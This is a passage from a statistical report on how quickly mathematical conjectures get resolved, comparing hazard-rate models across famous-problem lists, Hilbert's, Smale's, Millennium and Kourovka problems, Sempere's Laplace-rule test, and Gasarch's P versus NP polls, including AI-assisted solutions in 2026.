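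The constant-hazard model does better above 20 years. Hisano and Sornette found that the distributions of resolved times and open ages coincide in that range, apart from the four largest values. Under any model, the density of resolved times would be proportional to e^(−aτ) · f(τ), where f is the density of times to resolution, and the density of open ages would be proportional to e^(−aτ) · S(τ). These have the same shape only if f is proportional to S, which means the hazard is constant. This is probably the best evidence for a constant hazard in any of the four studies, though it concerns only conjectures that have already lasted two decades.

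Two other features of the data fit the model less well. First, the coinciding curves fall at about 2% a year, but the model predicts 3%. Subtracting the growth rate of conjectures from 2% would leave nothing for λ. More likely, the number of conjectures grew more slowly in earlier centuries, from which the longest waits come. Hisano and Sornette also suspect that steady growth is too simple an assumption. Second, the number of solutions grew by 3.5% a year, much faster than the number of conjectures, although the two should eventually grow at the same rate if the hazard is constant. The hazard may have been rising by 1.5% a year or more, as Bolton's objection would suggest, or Wikipedia's editors may remember recent solutions better than old ones.

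### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts began a separate study in 2014, also using conjectures from Wikipedia, and checked in 2020 which of them had changed status. The researchers drew a survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which properly accounts for problems that are still open. Bergal reports that an exponential with a half-life of 117 years fits the curve closely.

The page's summary rounds this to "about 100 years", but the figure is a half-life, while Hisano and Sornette's 100 years is a mean. A half-life of 117 years corresponds to a mean of 169 years. The hazard is therefore 0.59% a year, compared with 1% for Hisano and Sornette, and the chance that an open conjecture is resolved within a decade is 5.8%, compared with 9.5% (own calculation).

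Since the two lists came from the same encyclopedia, much of the gap must be due to method. Hisano and Sornette's estimate is proportional to the assumed growth rate, and growth of 1.1% a year instead of 2% would have given them the lower hazard. The Kaplan–Meier curve needs no growth rate, but AI Impacts fitted its exponential by using a spreadsheet function to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the curve's points. This gives a point based on three very old conjectures as much weight as one based on a hundred. If the old survivors are harder than average, as they would be in a mixture of easy and hard problems, they flatten the line and lengthen the half-life. The researchers also left out the last point, at 750 years, because no conjecture on the list was still open by then and zero has no logarithm. Bergal says that the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points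 and could easily be inaccurate.

There is no strong reason to prefer either number. For the first century after a conjecture is posed, I would trust the Kaplan–Meier curve more than a ratio multiplied by a growth rate. But the published half-life describes the whole curve, including its least reliable part.

### Whether mathematicians have become faster

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, used conjectures to cross-check a result from citation networks, the paper's main subject. Across 213 million publications, they had found that the number of papers grew exponentially while a measure of the knowledge in them grew only linearly. They reasoned that if knowledge were growing exponentially, mathematicians should need less and less time to prove a conjecture.

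The team collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960, using a Wikipedia list and advice from experts. They left out open and refuted conjectures because, they said, the time from "understanding to mastery" is unavailable for them. This is an odd reason to leave out refuted conjectures, which do have a time to resolution. Some years had several proofs, so the team averaged the times within each year, which left 32 yearly averages. Two measures of correlation showed only a weak relationship between the year of proof and the average time, and two tests for a trend found no significant change. The team concluded that people have been acquiring knowledge at a steady pace.

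The trouble is that the time to resolution of recently proved conjectures is a poor measure of how fast mathematicians are working. Let O(τ) be the number of open conjectures of age τ, and suppose that the hazard λ is the same at every age. In one year mathematicians resolve λ · O(τ) conjectures of each age, so the average time to resolution among that year's solutions is

Σ τ · λ · O(τ) / Σ λ · O(τ) = Σ τ · O(τ) / Σ O(τ).

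The resolution rate λ cancels, leaving the average age of the open conjectures, which depends on the past. If mathematicians became ten times faster overnight, they would resolve ten times as many conjectures that year, but the average time to resolution would not change.

It would later start to fall slowly as the stock of old problems ran down. The table shows what happens if the number of new conjectures grows by 2% a year and the hazard jumps once from 1% to 10% (own calculation).

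| Time | Conjectures resolved per year, relative to the level before the jump | Average time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the jump | 1 | 33 years |
| Just after the jump | 10 | 33 years |
| 10 years later | 5.8 | 29 years |
| 20 years later | 4.7 | 20 years |
| 30 years later | 4.9 | 13 years |

Kang and colleagues' yearly averages are far too noisy to show a fall from 33 to 29. Their average for 1998 is 221 years, because the Kepler conjecture was one of two proofs that year, and their average for 2003 is 23 years. A smaller change would be even harder to detect. Doubling the hazard from 1% to 2% would lower the average from 33 years to 25, but only after decades. To find out whether mathematicians have become faster, one would have to divide the number of conjectures resolved each year by the number open at the time. The study's sample contains no open conjectures, so it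 cannot be used to calculate this rate.

The paper prints the dates for all 61 conjectures, and they show a change that the tests on yearly averages missed. The median time to resolution was 22.5 years for the 30 conjectures proved by 1996 and 41 years for the 31 proved from 1998 on (own calculation). This rise seems to reflect a lack of recent, quickly proved conjectures on the list rather than a slowdown in mathematics. Fourteen of the earlier group took less than 20 years, compared with five of the later group, and no conjecture on the list dates from after 1993. A conjecture made in 2000 and proved in 2010 would have met the study's criteria. Many such conjectures exist, but few of them seem to have become famous enough for a list.

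Dates of proof also add some noise. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved Wagner's conjecture, about infinite collections of networks, in a series of twenty papers that appeared between 1983 and 2004. Kang and colleagues used 1983 as the date of proof, which gives a time of 13 years, while using 2004 would give 34.

### What fame does to a list

Mathematicians consider only some precise guesses worth naming as conjectures. A Quanta Magazine article (2019) on what makes a great conjecture puts difficulty first. It suggests that if somebody proves a conjecture within a few months, its author should perhaps have thought about it longer before announcing it. A conjecture that stays open for decades attracts attention for that reason. Hisano and Sornette therefore expect that their list is missing many conjectures resolved within a few years or a few decades.

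The dates in Kang and colleagues' table allow a rough estimate of how many quickly resolved conjectures are missing from it. With a hazard of 1% and growth of 2%, 45% of resolved conjectures should have taken less than 20 years, but only 31% of those in the table (19 conjectures) did. If the 42 slower ones are complete, there should be about 34 quick ones, so about 15 are missing (own calculation). This is a lower limit because it assumes that all conjectures are equally hard and that no slow ones are missing.

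If conjectures do differ in difficulty, the effect on the half-life can be large. Take the earlier example of 80 easy conjectures with a hazard of 6% a year and 20 hard ones with a hazard of 1%. Half of the hundred are resolved within 15 years. Suppose a conjecture gets onto a list only after it has been open for 20 years. About 40 of the hundred qualify, and 40% of these are hard, instead of 20%. The median time from posing to resolution for the listed conjectures is 41 years, nearly three times the median for all hundred (own calculation). This happens even if the data on each listed conjecture are correct, because the list leaves out conjectures that were resolved in their first 20 years.

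Leaving out open problems makes the mean time to resolution too low. Under the constant-hazard model with growth, resolved conjectures have a mean time of 1/(a + λ), which is 33 years for a hazard of 1%, while the mean for all conjectures is 100. Arbesman and Courtland's list of 18 problems and Kang and colleagues' list of 61 both leave out open problems, but they also consist of famous problems, which raises the mean, so the two biases partly cancel. The mean in Kang and colleagues' table is 55 years, between the 33 that the model predicts for resolved conjectures and the 100 for all conjectures. Three conjectures, which took 271, 357 and 387 years, account for 30% of the total time in the table, and without them the mean is 40 years.

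Bergal describes two further biases of memory. People may remember an old conjecture better if it was eventually solved, which would make the hazard of old conjectures look too high. Recently solved conjectures are also probably easier to remember than those solved long ago. Bergal says this matters only because the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has probably changed.

How much this matters depends on the conjecture being forecast. P versus NP is famous and has been open for decades, so it has been selected in roughly the same way as the conjectures on the lists, and their later hazard rates are a reasonable guide to it. A problem posed last year has not been selected this way, so the lists probably overstate how long it will take to resolve. They also contain almost no information about the first few years after a conjecture is posed, when a large share of ordinary conjectures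 may be resolved.

### P versus NP by 2024

Hisano and Sornette ended their preprint with a forecast of their own. They put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%, and concluded that the 50% in *New Scientist* was "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude. They say that they combined the 1% hazard with the growth in the number of mathematicians. The hazard alone gives the same number, however, if one starts the clock in 1971:

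1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%.

This is the chance that a conjecture posed in 1971 is resolved by 2024, as somebody might have estimated it in 1971. By January 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those 53 years. Under a constant hazard, the years without a solution do nothing to improve the chances in the years that remain, and only 12 remained. The forecast should have been

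1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) = 1 − e^(−0.12) = 11%.

The model was memoryless, and its authors forgot to use that property when they made the forecast.

Arbesman and Courtland probably made the same mistake. According to Hisano and Sornette, they used the cumulative distribution of all 18 times. Hisano and Sornette don't mention them discarding the problems solved in less than the 39 years that P versus NP had already been open. If they kept those problems, the 50% means that about half of the 18 were solved within 53 years. Otherwise, it means that half of the problems still open after 39 years were solved in the next 14, which would require a hazard of about 5% a year. Kang and colleagues' conjectures suggest that this is unlikely. Mathematicians proved 42 of the 61 (69%) within 53 years, but only seven of the 26 still unproved after 39 years (27%) in the next 14 (own calculation).

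The table applies the same correction to three estimates of the hazard. The first row assumes that the *New Scientist* figure describes a half-life of 53 years. All the forecasts except the 50% and the 41% are this report's own calculations.

| Source of the hazard | Half-life | Mean | Solved by 2024, counting from 1971 | Solved by 2024, given that it was open in January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
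| Arbesman and Courtland | 53 years | 76 years | 50% | 15% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 69 years | 100 years | 41% | 11% |
| Bergal | 117 years | 169 years | 27% | 7% |

The choice of list matters less than the choice of column, and Bolton's objection matters even less over such a short period. If the hazard was 1% in 2012 and rose by 1.5% a year after that, the corrected forecast goes from 11% to 12%. Over a century, the same growth would make a large difference.

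The year 2024 passed without a solution. That outcome was about one and a half times as likely under the corrected forecast of 11% as under the published 41%, so it is only weak evidence for the correction, which the arithmetic requires anyway.

P versus NP is still open at the end of 2026. In June of that year *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, predicted that neither people nor machines would settle it in the writer's lifetime. It argued that the problem is far harder than outsiders realise, because fast algorithms can work in ways unrelated to a problem's apparent meaning.

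## Problem lists fixed in advance and followed

The people who drew up the lists in those four studies already knew which conjectures mathematicians had solved. A fixed list avoids this because somebody writes down a set of open problems at a known date and others then track what happens to them. Whether a problem is later solved or forgotten therefore doesn't affect whether it is on the list. The hazard is the number of resolutions divided by the total years open, so calculating it doesn't require guessing how fast mathematicians pose new conjectures.

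The count of years a problem has been open has to start at the date of the list. The Riemann hypothesis was already 41 years old when David Hilbert listed it in 1900, but he would have left it out if somebody had proved it in 1890. No resolution from those 41 years could appear on the list, so counting them would make the yearly chance that an open problem is resolved look too low.

One bias remains, because compilers choose problems for their importance and difficulty. Steve Smale, who published a list of 18 in 1998, looked for problems that had simple and preferably precise statements, that he knew personally, and whose solutions he believed would matter greatly for the mathematics of the next century. The compiler's taste can greatly affect how quickly the problems on a list are solved. Edmund Landau listed four problems about prime numbers in 1912, and all four were still open in 2021.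 At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of all four staying open that long is about 1.3%. William Thurston listed 24 questions about three-dimensional spaces in 1982, and mathematicians had answered 22 of them by 2012, which implies a hazard of about 8% a year (own calculation). A rate from one list is therefore a guide only to problems that would have been chosen in much the same way.

### Hilbert's 23 problems

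Hilbert presented ten problems at a congress in Paris on 8 August 1900 and published the full list of 23 soon afterwards. Two of the 23 are too vague to score as solved or unsolved. The fourth is to find geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths, but Hilbert didn't make clear what would count as a full answer. The 23rd is to further develop the calculus of variations, the study of curves and surfaces that make some quantity as small as possible. Hilbert made it general to draw attention to a neglected field.

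Mathematicians agree that nine of the other 21 are fully resolved. The answers came in 1900, 1924, 1927, 1934, 1957, 1958, 1970, 1989 and 1998. For a problem with several parts, the date is that of the last part to be resolved. Even these dates depend on how one reads each problem. The 21st asks whether differential equations with certain prescribed properties always exist. Josip Plemelj showed in 1908, 8 years after the problem was posed, that they do for one class of equations. Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample for a stricter class in 1989, 89 years after it was posed.

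On a generous reading, mathematicians have resolved four more: the second, fifth, 13th and 15th. The 13th is whether one can solve the general equation of the seventh degree by combining functions of only two variables. Mathematicians settled this for continuous functions in 1957, but Hilbert probably meant algebraic functions, and that version is still open. The first problem, the continuum hypothesis, is dropped from the count as unresolved in 1963, when it was shown to be independent of the axioms. The remaining seven were open, at least in part, at the end of 2024.

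The strict count gives nine resolutions in 1,884 problem-years of waiting, which is a hazard of 0.48% a year and a half-life of 145 years. The generous count gives 13 resolutions in 1,654 problem-years, which is a hazard of 0.79% a year and a half-life of 88 years (own calculation). With a hazard of 1% a year, about 15 of the 21 problems would have been resolved by the end of 2024. With AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years, about 11 would have been. Hilbert's list fits the AI Impacts half-life better.

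The list is also old enough to show whether the hazard has changed. The next table uses the strict count (own calculation).

| Period | Total years open | Resolved | Expected at 0.48% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 935 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 1951–2000 | 685 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 2001–2024 | 264 | 0 | 1.3 |

A constant hazard fits these numbers well. It would leave the last row empty 28% of the time by chance, so the empty row is not strong evidence of a slowdown. With nine events, though, a doubling or halving of the hazard could easily go unnoticed.

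The strict count has not changed in 2025 or 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is only part of Hilbert's eighth problem, which also includes Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), both still open. In March 2025 Deng, Hani and Ma published a derivation of the equations of fluid flow from Newton's laws for colliding particles. This would settle only part of the sixth problem, on the axioms of physics, and only under one reading of that part.

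### Smale's list and the Millennium problems

Smale wrote his list because Vladimir Arnold, then vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, had asked several mathematicians for problems for the 21st century. Two of the 18 problems are hard to score. The eighth is to model how prices adjust in an economy, and the last concerns the limits of intelligence.

Mathematicians had resolved three of the other 16 by the end of 2024. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002. In the same year, Warwick Tucker proved that the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos, has the properties that computer simulations had suggested. Several teams, working from 2008 to 2016, resolved the third problem, which asked how to solve polynomial equations quickly in the average case. Across the 16 problems, there were three resolutions in a combined 364 years of waiting, or 0.8% per problem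 per year (own calculation).

Four more fell in 2026, all with heavy use of AI:

- The Jacobian conjecture concerns when one can reverse a map made of polynomials. Levent Alpöge published a counterexample in three variables in July. It refutes the conjecture as Smale stated it, for any number of variables, but the two-variable case is still open.
- Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved in November that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid.
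- Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on the same day.
- OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming four days later. Linear programming means finding the best solution under linear constraints, and Smale had asked for a method whose number of steps does not depend on how large the numbers are.

Seven of the 16 problems are now resolved. In 2025 and 2026, the problems still open were resolved at a rate of about 16% a year, 20 times the earlier rate. This estimate is based on only four resolutions, but the lower end of its 95% interval is still above 4% (own calculation).

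The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven Millennium Prize problems on 24 May 2000. They are the easiest to score, since specialists wrote an official description of each. If the hazard is 1% a year, the expected number resolved in 26 years is

7 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × 26)) = 7 × 0.229 = 1.6.

By the end of 2024, the expected number of resolutions was 1.5, and the actual number was one, the Poincaré conjecture. That is consistent with a hazard of 1% a year, but also with much lower and higher rates. One resolution in 150 years of combined waiting gives an estimate of 0.7% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 3.7% (own calculation).

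The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis then brought the number resolved to three. This total is not very surprising either, since a constant 1% chance per problem per year would produce three or more in 26 years about 20% of the time. The timing is more unusual, because at that rate the chance that at least two of the six remaining problems would be resolved in 2025 and 2026 was about 0.6%. There was already a reason to single out these two years, since AI systems began to resolve conjectures then. If the period is instead chosen afterwards, the chance of such a pair in at least one of the 13 two-year periods since 2000 is about 7% (own calculation).

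The exact wording of a problem also affects when it counts as resolved. The institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem accepts any of four results, two of which allow a smooth outside force, so OpenAI's proof of September 2026 was enough to resolve it. Smale's version has no outside force, so it stayed open until November. A count based on prizes would still show only one solution on the Millennium list, and would have shown none before 2010, when the institute recognised Perelman's proof.

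| List | Problems scored | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Hazard up to then | Resolved by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert (1900), strict count | 21 | 9 | 0.5% | 9 |
| Hilbert (1900), generous count | 21 | 13 | 0.8% | 13 |
| Smale (1998) | 16 | 3 | 0.8% | 7 |
| Millennium (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0.7% | 3 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence because the lists overlap. Four of the Millennium problems are also on Smale's list, so the Poincaré conjecture counts in both rows. Merging the lists leaves 19 different problems. Three of them had been resolved by the end of 2024, which gives a hazard of 0.7% (own calculation).

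### The Kourovka Notebook

These compilers were all looking for landmark problems, but group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry, has a much broader list. M. I. Kargapolov proposed it on 16 February 1965 at a meeting in Kourovka, a village near Sverdlovsk, and a new issue has appeared every two to four years since. More than 500 people have contributed problems. Khukhro and Mazurov (2014) maintain the collection, *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook*, which reached its 21st issue in 2026. They archive the solved problems with a reference to each solution, so one can reconstruct what happened to the problems in the first issue.

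That issue now has 80 entries, 60 solved and 20 open. The table tracks 79 of them and omits one solved entry that has no clear date. It compares the number still open with two models described earlier: a constant hazard, here 3.1% a year, and a gamma mixture of easy and hard problems, here with k = 0.43 and θ = 2.6 (own calculation).

| Years since 1965 | Still open | Constant hazard | Gamma mixture | Actual hazard since the previous row |
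|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 58 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 30 | 42 | 31 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 24 | 31 | 27 | 2.2% |
| 61 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 0.6% |

A constant hazard clearly does not fit these data. Mathematicians solved half of the problems in ten years, and the hazard then fell to less than a tenth of its starting value. The mixture fits all four rows closely, though partly because k and θ were chosen to match the first and last rows. We would expect this pattern if lists of famous conjectures look exponential only because they leave out problems that were solved quickly. After three decades, the hazard in the Notebook had fallen to about the 0.6% a year that AI Impacts found for famous conjectures.

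The fitted mixture also roughly corrects the random-moment rule. At ages well above θ, the mixture's hazard is about 0.43/t, less than half the rule's 1/t. A 60-year-old problem of this kind would have about a 6% chance of being resolved in the next decade, compared with 14% under the rule (own calculation).

The first row calls for caution for two reasons. Some proposers were evidently close to an answer when they posed their problems. N. F. Sesekin and A. L. Shmel'kin, for example, each published a solution to their own problem within three years. The list has also changed. Its numbers run to 1.90, but 11 are missing because the editors remove a problem at its author's request, usually because it was badly conceived or is no longer of interest. If all 11 had stayed on the list as open problems, 31 of 90 would be open today instead of 20 of 79.

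The form of the question seems to matter as well. Sixteen of the 80 entries are open-ended and call for a description, a classification or a set of conditions, such as "Describe the automorphism group of a free solvable group". The other 64 are yes-or-no questions or call for a specific construction or algorithm. Mathematicians have solved 54 of those 64, or 84%, but only 6 of the 16 open-ended ones, or 38% (own calculation). Sorting the entries takes some judgement, but the gap is too wide for a few doubtful cases to explain. Open-ended problems may be harder, or it may be less clear to the editors when a partial description counts as a solution.

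The first issue still has the 20 open entries it had in 2022. The first three issues, from 1965 to 1969, had 58 open entries in total when the 20th issue appeared in 2022. Mathematicians resolved one of these by the end of 2024, a hazard of about 0.6% a year. AI systems resolved three more in 2026, which raises the hazard for 2025 and 2026 to nearly 3% a year (own calculation). The editors count an AI solution only after a mathematician has confirmed it, and two more solutions to entries in these issues await confirmation.

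One of the three, from 1969, is solved in *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026), which presents eight solutions. A sequel, *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026), presents further solutions, all found with AI assistance. According to the sequel, several needed only a finite computer search, the right reference or a short argument. Few short solutions should be left to find if every problem that stayed open were hard, so difficulty may not be the only reason the hazard falls with age. Some of the Notebook's problems had probably stayed open because hardly anyone was working on them.

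The newest problems are also being answered quickly. The 21st issue added 150, and in a sample of 88 of them (numbers 21.29 to 21.76 and 21.111 to 21.150) the editors had accepted full or partial answers to 20 (23%) by October 2026. They credit seven of the 20 to AI systems, and two had been answered in the literature before they were posed. Mathematicians had solved 10 (13%) of the 79 entries from 1965 by the end of 1966 (own calculation). Part of the difference is that a preprint now appears within days, while a journal article in the 1960s could take a year or more.

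### A test of Laplace's rule on 206 conjectures

Unlike the lists above, Sempere's list in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* was made specifically to test a forecasting rule. Working for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, Sempere took 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022 and estimated the year in which each was posed. Laplace's rule uses only a conjecture's age to calculate the chance that it will be resolved by a given date.

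Sempere took the conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics, but not from the other lists that the page links to. Sempere skipped any conjecture without its own article or a substantial section in another one, since its date and what later happened to it would be too hard to trace. Sempere also left out the section on combinatorial games and many conjectures about primes, mostly because their entries were too short. Where several problems were equivalent, Sempere kept the oldest formulation. If a conjecture is found to have been solved before November 2022, Sempere's rule is to remove it rather than count it as a success.

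The table gives Sempere's 90% intervals alongside the expected numbers from Laplace's rule and from the two hazard rates estimated in the studies of famous conjectures. The last two rows are this report's own calculations.

| Forecast | Resolved in 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 90% interval | 6 to 16 | 11 to 24 | 23 to 40 |
| Laplace's rule, expected number | 11 | 17 | 31 |
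| Constant hazard of 1% | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Constant hazard of 0.59% | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The three-year count can't distinguish these forecasts very well. Six resolutions is the expected number under a 1% hazard, but it also falls inside the interval for Laplace's rule. The ten-year count is more useful because the expected numbers under both constant hazards fall outside the interval.

The three-year period ended in November 2025, but Sempere does not appear to have published a result. That count would be useful because it would exclude the solutions of 2026. The five-year count, due in November 2027, will include the Riemann hypothesis and whatever else AI systems have resolved by then. If that total falls inside the interval, the rule may have been right, or it may have been too optimistic about human mathematicians and AI solutions raised the total.

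One reader raised a related objection, that the outcomes are correlated. Anything that sped up or slowed down mathematics as a whole would affect many of the 206 conjectures at once, making the experiment more like a single draw of a yearly rate than 206 separate tests. Sempere's published code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, draws each outcome independently, so the intervals don't account for this correlation.

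A simple model shows how much it could matter. Suppose that all the chances are multiplied by a common factor, which averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If N is the number resolved and m is its expected value, then

variance of N ≈ independent variance + (0.5 × m)².

For three years, the expected number m is 10.7. If the problems were independent, the variance would be about 10, giving a standard deviation of 3.2 and a 90% interval of 6–16. Including the variation common to all the problems raises the standard deviation to 6.2 and widens the interval to roughly 1–21. For ten years, the interval widens from 23–40 to roughly 4–58 (own calculation), which covers every forecast in the table. A longer list would not narrow the interval much relative to the expected number, because the common part of the standard deviation grows in proportion to that number.

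Observing several separate periods would help more. Sempere suggests doing this without waiting, by taking the Wikipedia page as it stood in 2015, counting how many of its problems were resolved by 2018, adjusting Laplace's rule to fit, and checking whether the adjusted rule predicts the number resolved by 2022. AI Impacts came close to doing this with the list Bergal describes, but its data seem to contain no conjecture resolved between 2014 and 2020, which suggests the 2020 update missed some.

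Anyone could still do the missing three-year count, because Sempere (2022) deposited the full dataset for *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, along with a file explaining why some conjectures were left out and a link to the exact revision of the Wikipedia page.

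## What mathematicians predicted

A base rate uses only the fact that a problem is open and, in some models, its age. People who work on the problem also know which methods have failed and whether anyone has a plan of attack, so we might expect them to predict more accurately when it will be resolved. The fullest record of such predictions is for P versus NP. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled other researchers about it three times and published many of their answers with their names.

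### Three polls on P versus NP

For the first poll, reported in *The P=?NP Poll*, Gasarch (2002) spent six months posting the questions to theory newsgroups and emailing theorists. Exactly 100 people answered, and 79 gave a date or said "never". For the second, Gasarch (2011) asked for answers by email and did not count comments left on the blog; 152 people replied. The third poll used an online form, which 124 people filled in. None of the three groups was a random sample of experts, and in the third, only 61 of the 94 people who gave their highest degree had a doctorate.

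Gasarch (2019), in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, compares the poll results. The polls are named after the years they were published, but people answered them in 2001, 2011 and 2018. In the table, "never" counts as later than 2100, and the medians and hazards were calculated for this report.

| Poll | Views on the date | Expected a resolution before 2100 | Median date | Constant hazard with that median |
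|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 79 | 62 (78%) | late 2030s | 1.9% |
| 2012 | 144 | 81 (56%) | about 2080 | 1.0% |
| 2019 | 124 | 84 (68%) | early 2050s | 2.0% |

The last median is approximate, because the published counts for 2019 add up to 132 answers from 124 people. Gasarch gives the share expecting a resolution before 2100 as 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019, and is amazed by the rise after 2012, since there had been little or no progress on the problem. But those percentages include people who gave no date, 21 in 2002 and none in 2019. Among people who gave a date, the share expecting a resolution before 2100 was highest in 2002.

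A constant yearly hazard fits the middle decades of the later polls well. For the 2012 poll, a hazard of 1% a year from 2011 would put 24% of the dates before 2040 and 38% before 2060, and the actual shares were 26% and 36%. For the 2019 poll, a hazard of 2% a year would give 34% and 56%, and the actual shares were 37% and 56%. The fit is worse at the ends. In the 2012 poll, only two people chose a date before 2020, compared with 11 under the model. In the 2019 poll, 32% chose a date after 2100 or "never", compared with 20% under the model (own calculation).

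This doesn't mean the respondents believed in a constant hazard. Each gave one date, so the spread reflects disagreement between people and is little evidence of how unsure each person was. If everyone had believed in a hazard of 1% and named the year by which the chance of a resolution reached one half, they would all have named the same year.

### Dates that recede

Michael Sipser predicted in the mid-1970s that somebody would solve P versus NP by the end of the century, and bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold on it. After losing and paying the bet, Sipser predicted a solution by about 2025 but declined to bet again. Jim Owings had also expected a solution by 2000, but by the time of Gasarch's first poll he thought it would take more than fifty years and might never happen. Jeff Hirst recalled being sure in the mid-1980s that the answer would come by 1990, but changed his prediction to 2100.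 Gasarch's date moved furthest, from 2100 in the first poll to 2525 in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2019). He took the year 2525 from a pop song, but he chose a distant date because P versus NP may be where Fermat's Last Theorem was in the mid-1600s, with most of the necessary mathematics still to be invented.

A receding date can be consistent with good forecasting. Under a constant hazard, the median date should recede by one year for every year that passes without a solution. Lance Fortnow, who said 2050 in the first poll, wrote in the third, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." Under the random-moment rule, the median remaining life equals the problem's present age, so the date should recede by two years every year. Counting from 1971, that rule would have given 2031 in the first poll and 2065 in the third. The respondents' median moved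 by about 15 years between those polls, close to the 17 years expected under a constant hazard, but its jump to 2080 in the second poll fits neither rule (own calculation).

A predicted date that does not change needs more explanation. Clyde Kruskal answered 2036 in the first poll and repeated it in the third, "so that I can be wrong only once". If he meant that a solution has an even chance of arriving by 2036, the implied hazard rose from 2% a year in 2001 to nearly 4% in 2018 (own calculation). Such a rise would make sense if the field had moved closer to a proof, but few respondents thought it had.

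### The predictions that have expired

Seventeen people in the first poll named a year before 2020. They included Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the field, who said 2012, and László Lovász, who said 2017. Of the 13 who chose the 2020s, at least eight gave 2020 or 2025 in their printed comments, so at least 25 of the 79 predictions have now failed. In the second poll, two people chose the 2010s. Lipton (2011) predicted 12 December 2012, perhaps not very seriously. Lipton's co-author Ken Regan stayed with an earlier prediction of 2030–2040.

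The 25 failed predictions out of 79 are weak evidence against the respondents because they all depend on one fact, that P versus NP is still open. If the 2002 answers are treated as a probability distribution, they gave the problem about a two-thirds chance of staying open until now. An annual hazard of 1.9% from 2001 gives a 62% chance of this, and the base rate of 1% gives 78%. The outcome therefore favours the base rate over the respondents by a factor of only 1.25 (own calculation).

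Distinguishing a hazard of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence would require following about 110 problems for ten years, or more problems if their outcomes are correlated (own calculation). Testing whether experts can identify which problems will be solved first would require fewer resolutions, but it would need predictions about many problems from the same people. Lipton and Regan remarked in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* that hardly any data on odds exist apart from those for P versus NP.

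Stephen Fenner offered in 2002 to bet $5,000 that the problem would outlast five years, $1,000 for ten years, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. Fenner would have won the first three. The falling stakes show falling confidence, but bets would be a better record if people stated the odds, because stakes alone can't be turned into probabilities. Bob Tarjan came closer to a usable forecast, with a half-life of 25 to 50 more years, but added that he wouldn't bet on a solution before 2100. If the chance of a solution were the same in every year the problem remained open, that half-life would imply a 74% to 93% chance of a solution by 2100 (own calculation). Either Tarjan wanted very good odds or he expected the yearly chance to fall as the problem aged.

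### Whether insiders know more

Gasarch also compared experts, meaning people known to have thought seriously about P versus NP, with everyone else. In 2019, 55% of the experts expected a resolution before 2100, compared with 69% of the others. Expertise seems to make people more cautious, which so far would have made their predictions more accurate. But the expert group was probably tiny. Gasarch doesn't give its size, but the experts' answers on whether computers can factor numbers quickly split 31%, 62% and 7%, which fits four, eight and one out of 13 people. The 55% to 45% split on P versus NP fits six and five out of 11. If so, the gap would close if one or two experts changed their minds (own calculation).

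In the comments, Andy Klapper pointed out that P versus NP, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, had no programme, meaning a list of steps that would settle the question if someone could prove them. Jin-Yi Cai saw no substantial progress in thirty years and predicted a resolution in 2100. Regan argued that thirty years of modern research contained as many hours of thought as Fermat's problem had received in three centuries, and concluded that a resolution in the 2030s was realistic. This inside knowledge was sensible to consider, but it led to dates decades apart, and nobody had a tested way to convert it into years.

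Some respondents rejected the question. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that nobody can give decent probabilities for events that depend on new knowledge. This is a persuasive objection to predicting the date of one proof from its likely contents, but a weaker one to using base rates, since one can count how often problems are solved without knowing how anyone will solve them. Still, forecasting from a base rate means assuming that the future will resemble the past, and new knowledge can change the rate, as AI did in 2026.

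Regan raises a different objection in Lipton (2020): P versus NP has been open so long that data on other conjectures are becoming less useful for predicting it. That seems premature, because 19 of the 61 conjectures in Kang and colleagues' list took more than 53 years to prove, so there are still cases to compare it with.

### When, and which way

The polls are best known for a different question, whether P equals NP. The share answering that they differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, which *Guess Which Way?* (Lipton, 2024) describes as growing confidence. Most of the rise came from fewer people declining to choose. Among those who picked a side, the share hardly changed, at 87%, 91% and 88% (own calculation).

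Near-agreement about the answer is little help in predicting the date. Gasarch is "100% sure" that P and NP differ but expects to wait five centuries for a proof. The expected date can still depend on the expected answer, because equality and inequality might take very different times to prove. A single clever algorithm could prove that P equals NP, while a proof that they differ has to rule out every possible algorithm. Marius Zimand relied on this difference in 2002 when he predicted a proof within ten years if they are equal and none for at least a century if they aren't. On that view, each year without a proof makes inequality more likely and a quick resolution less likely, as in the mixture of easy and hard problems.

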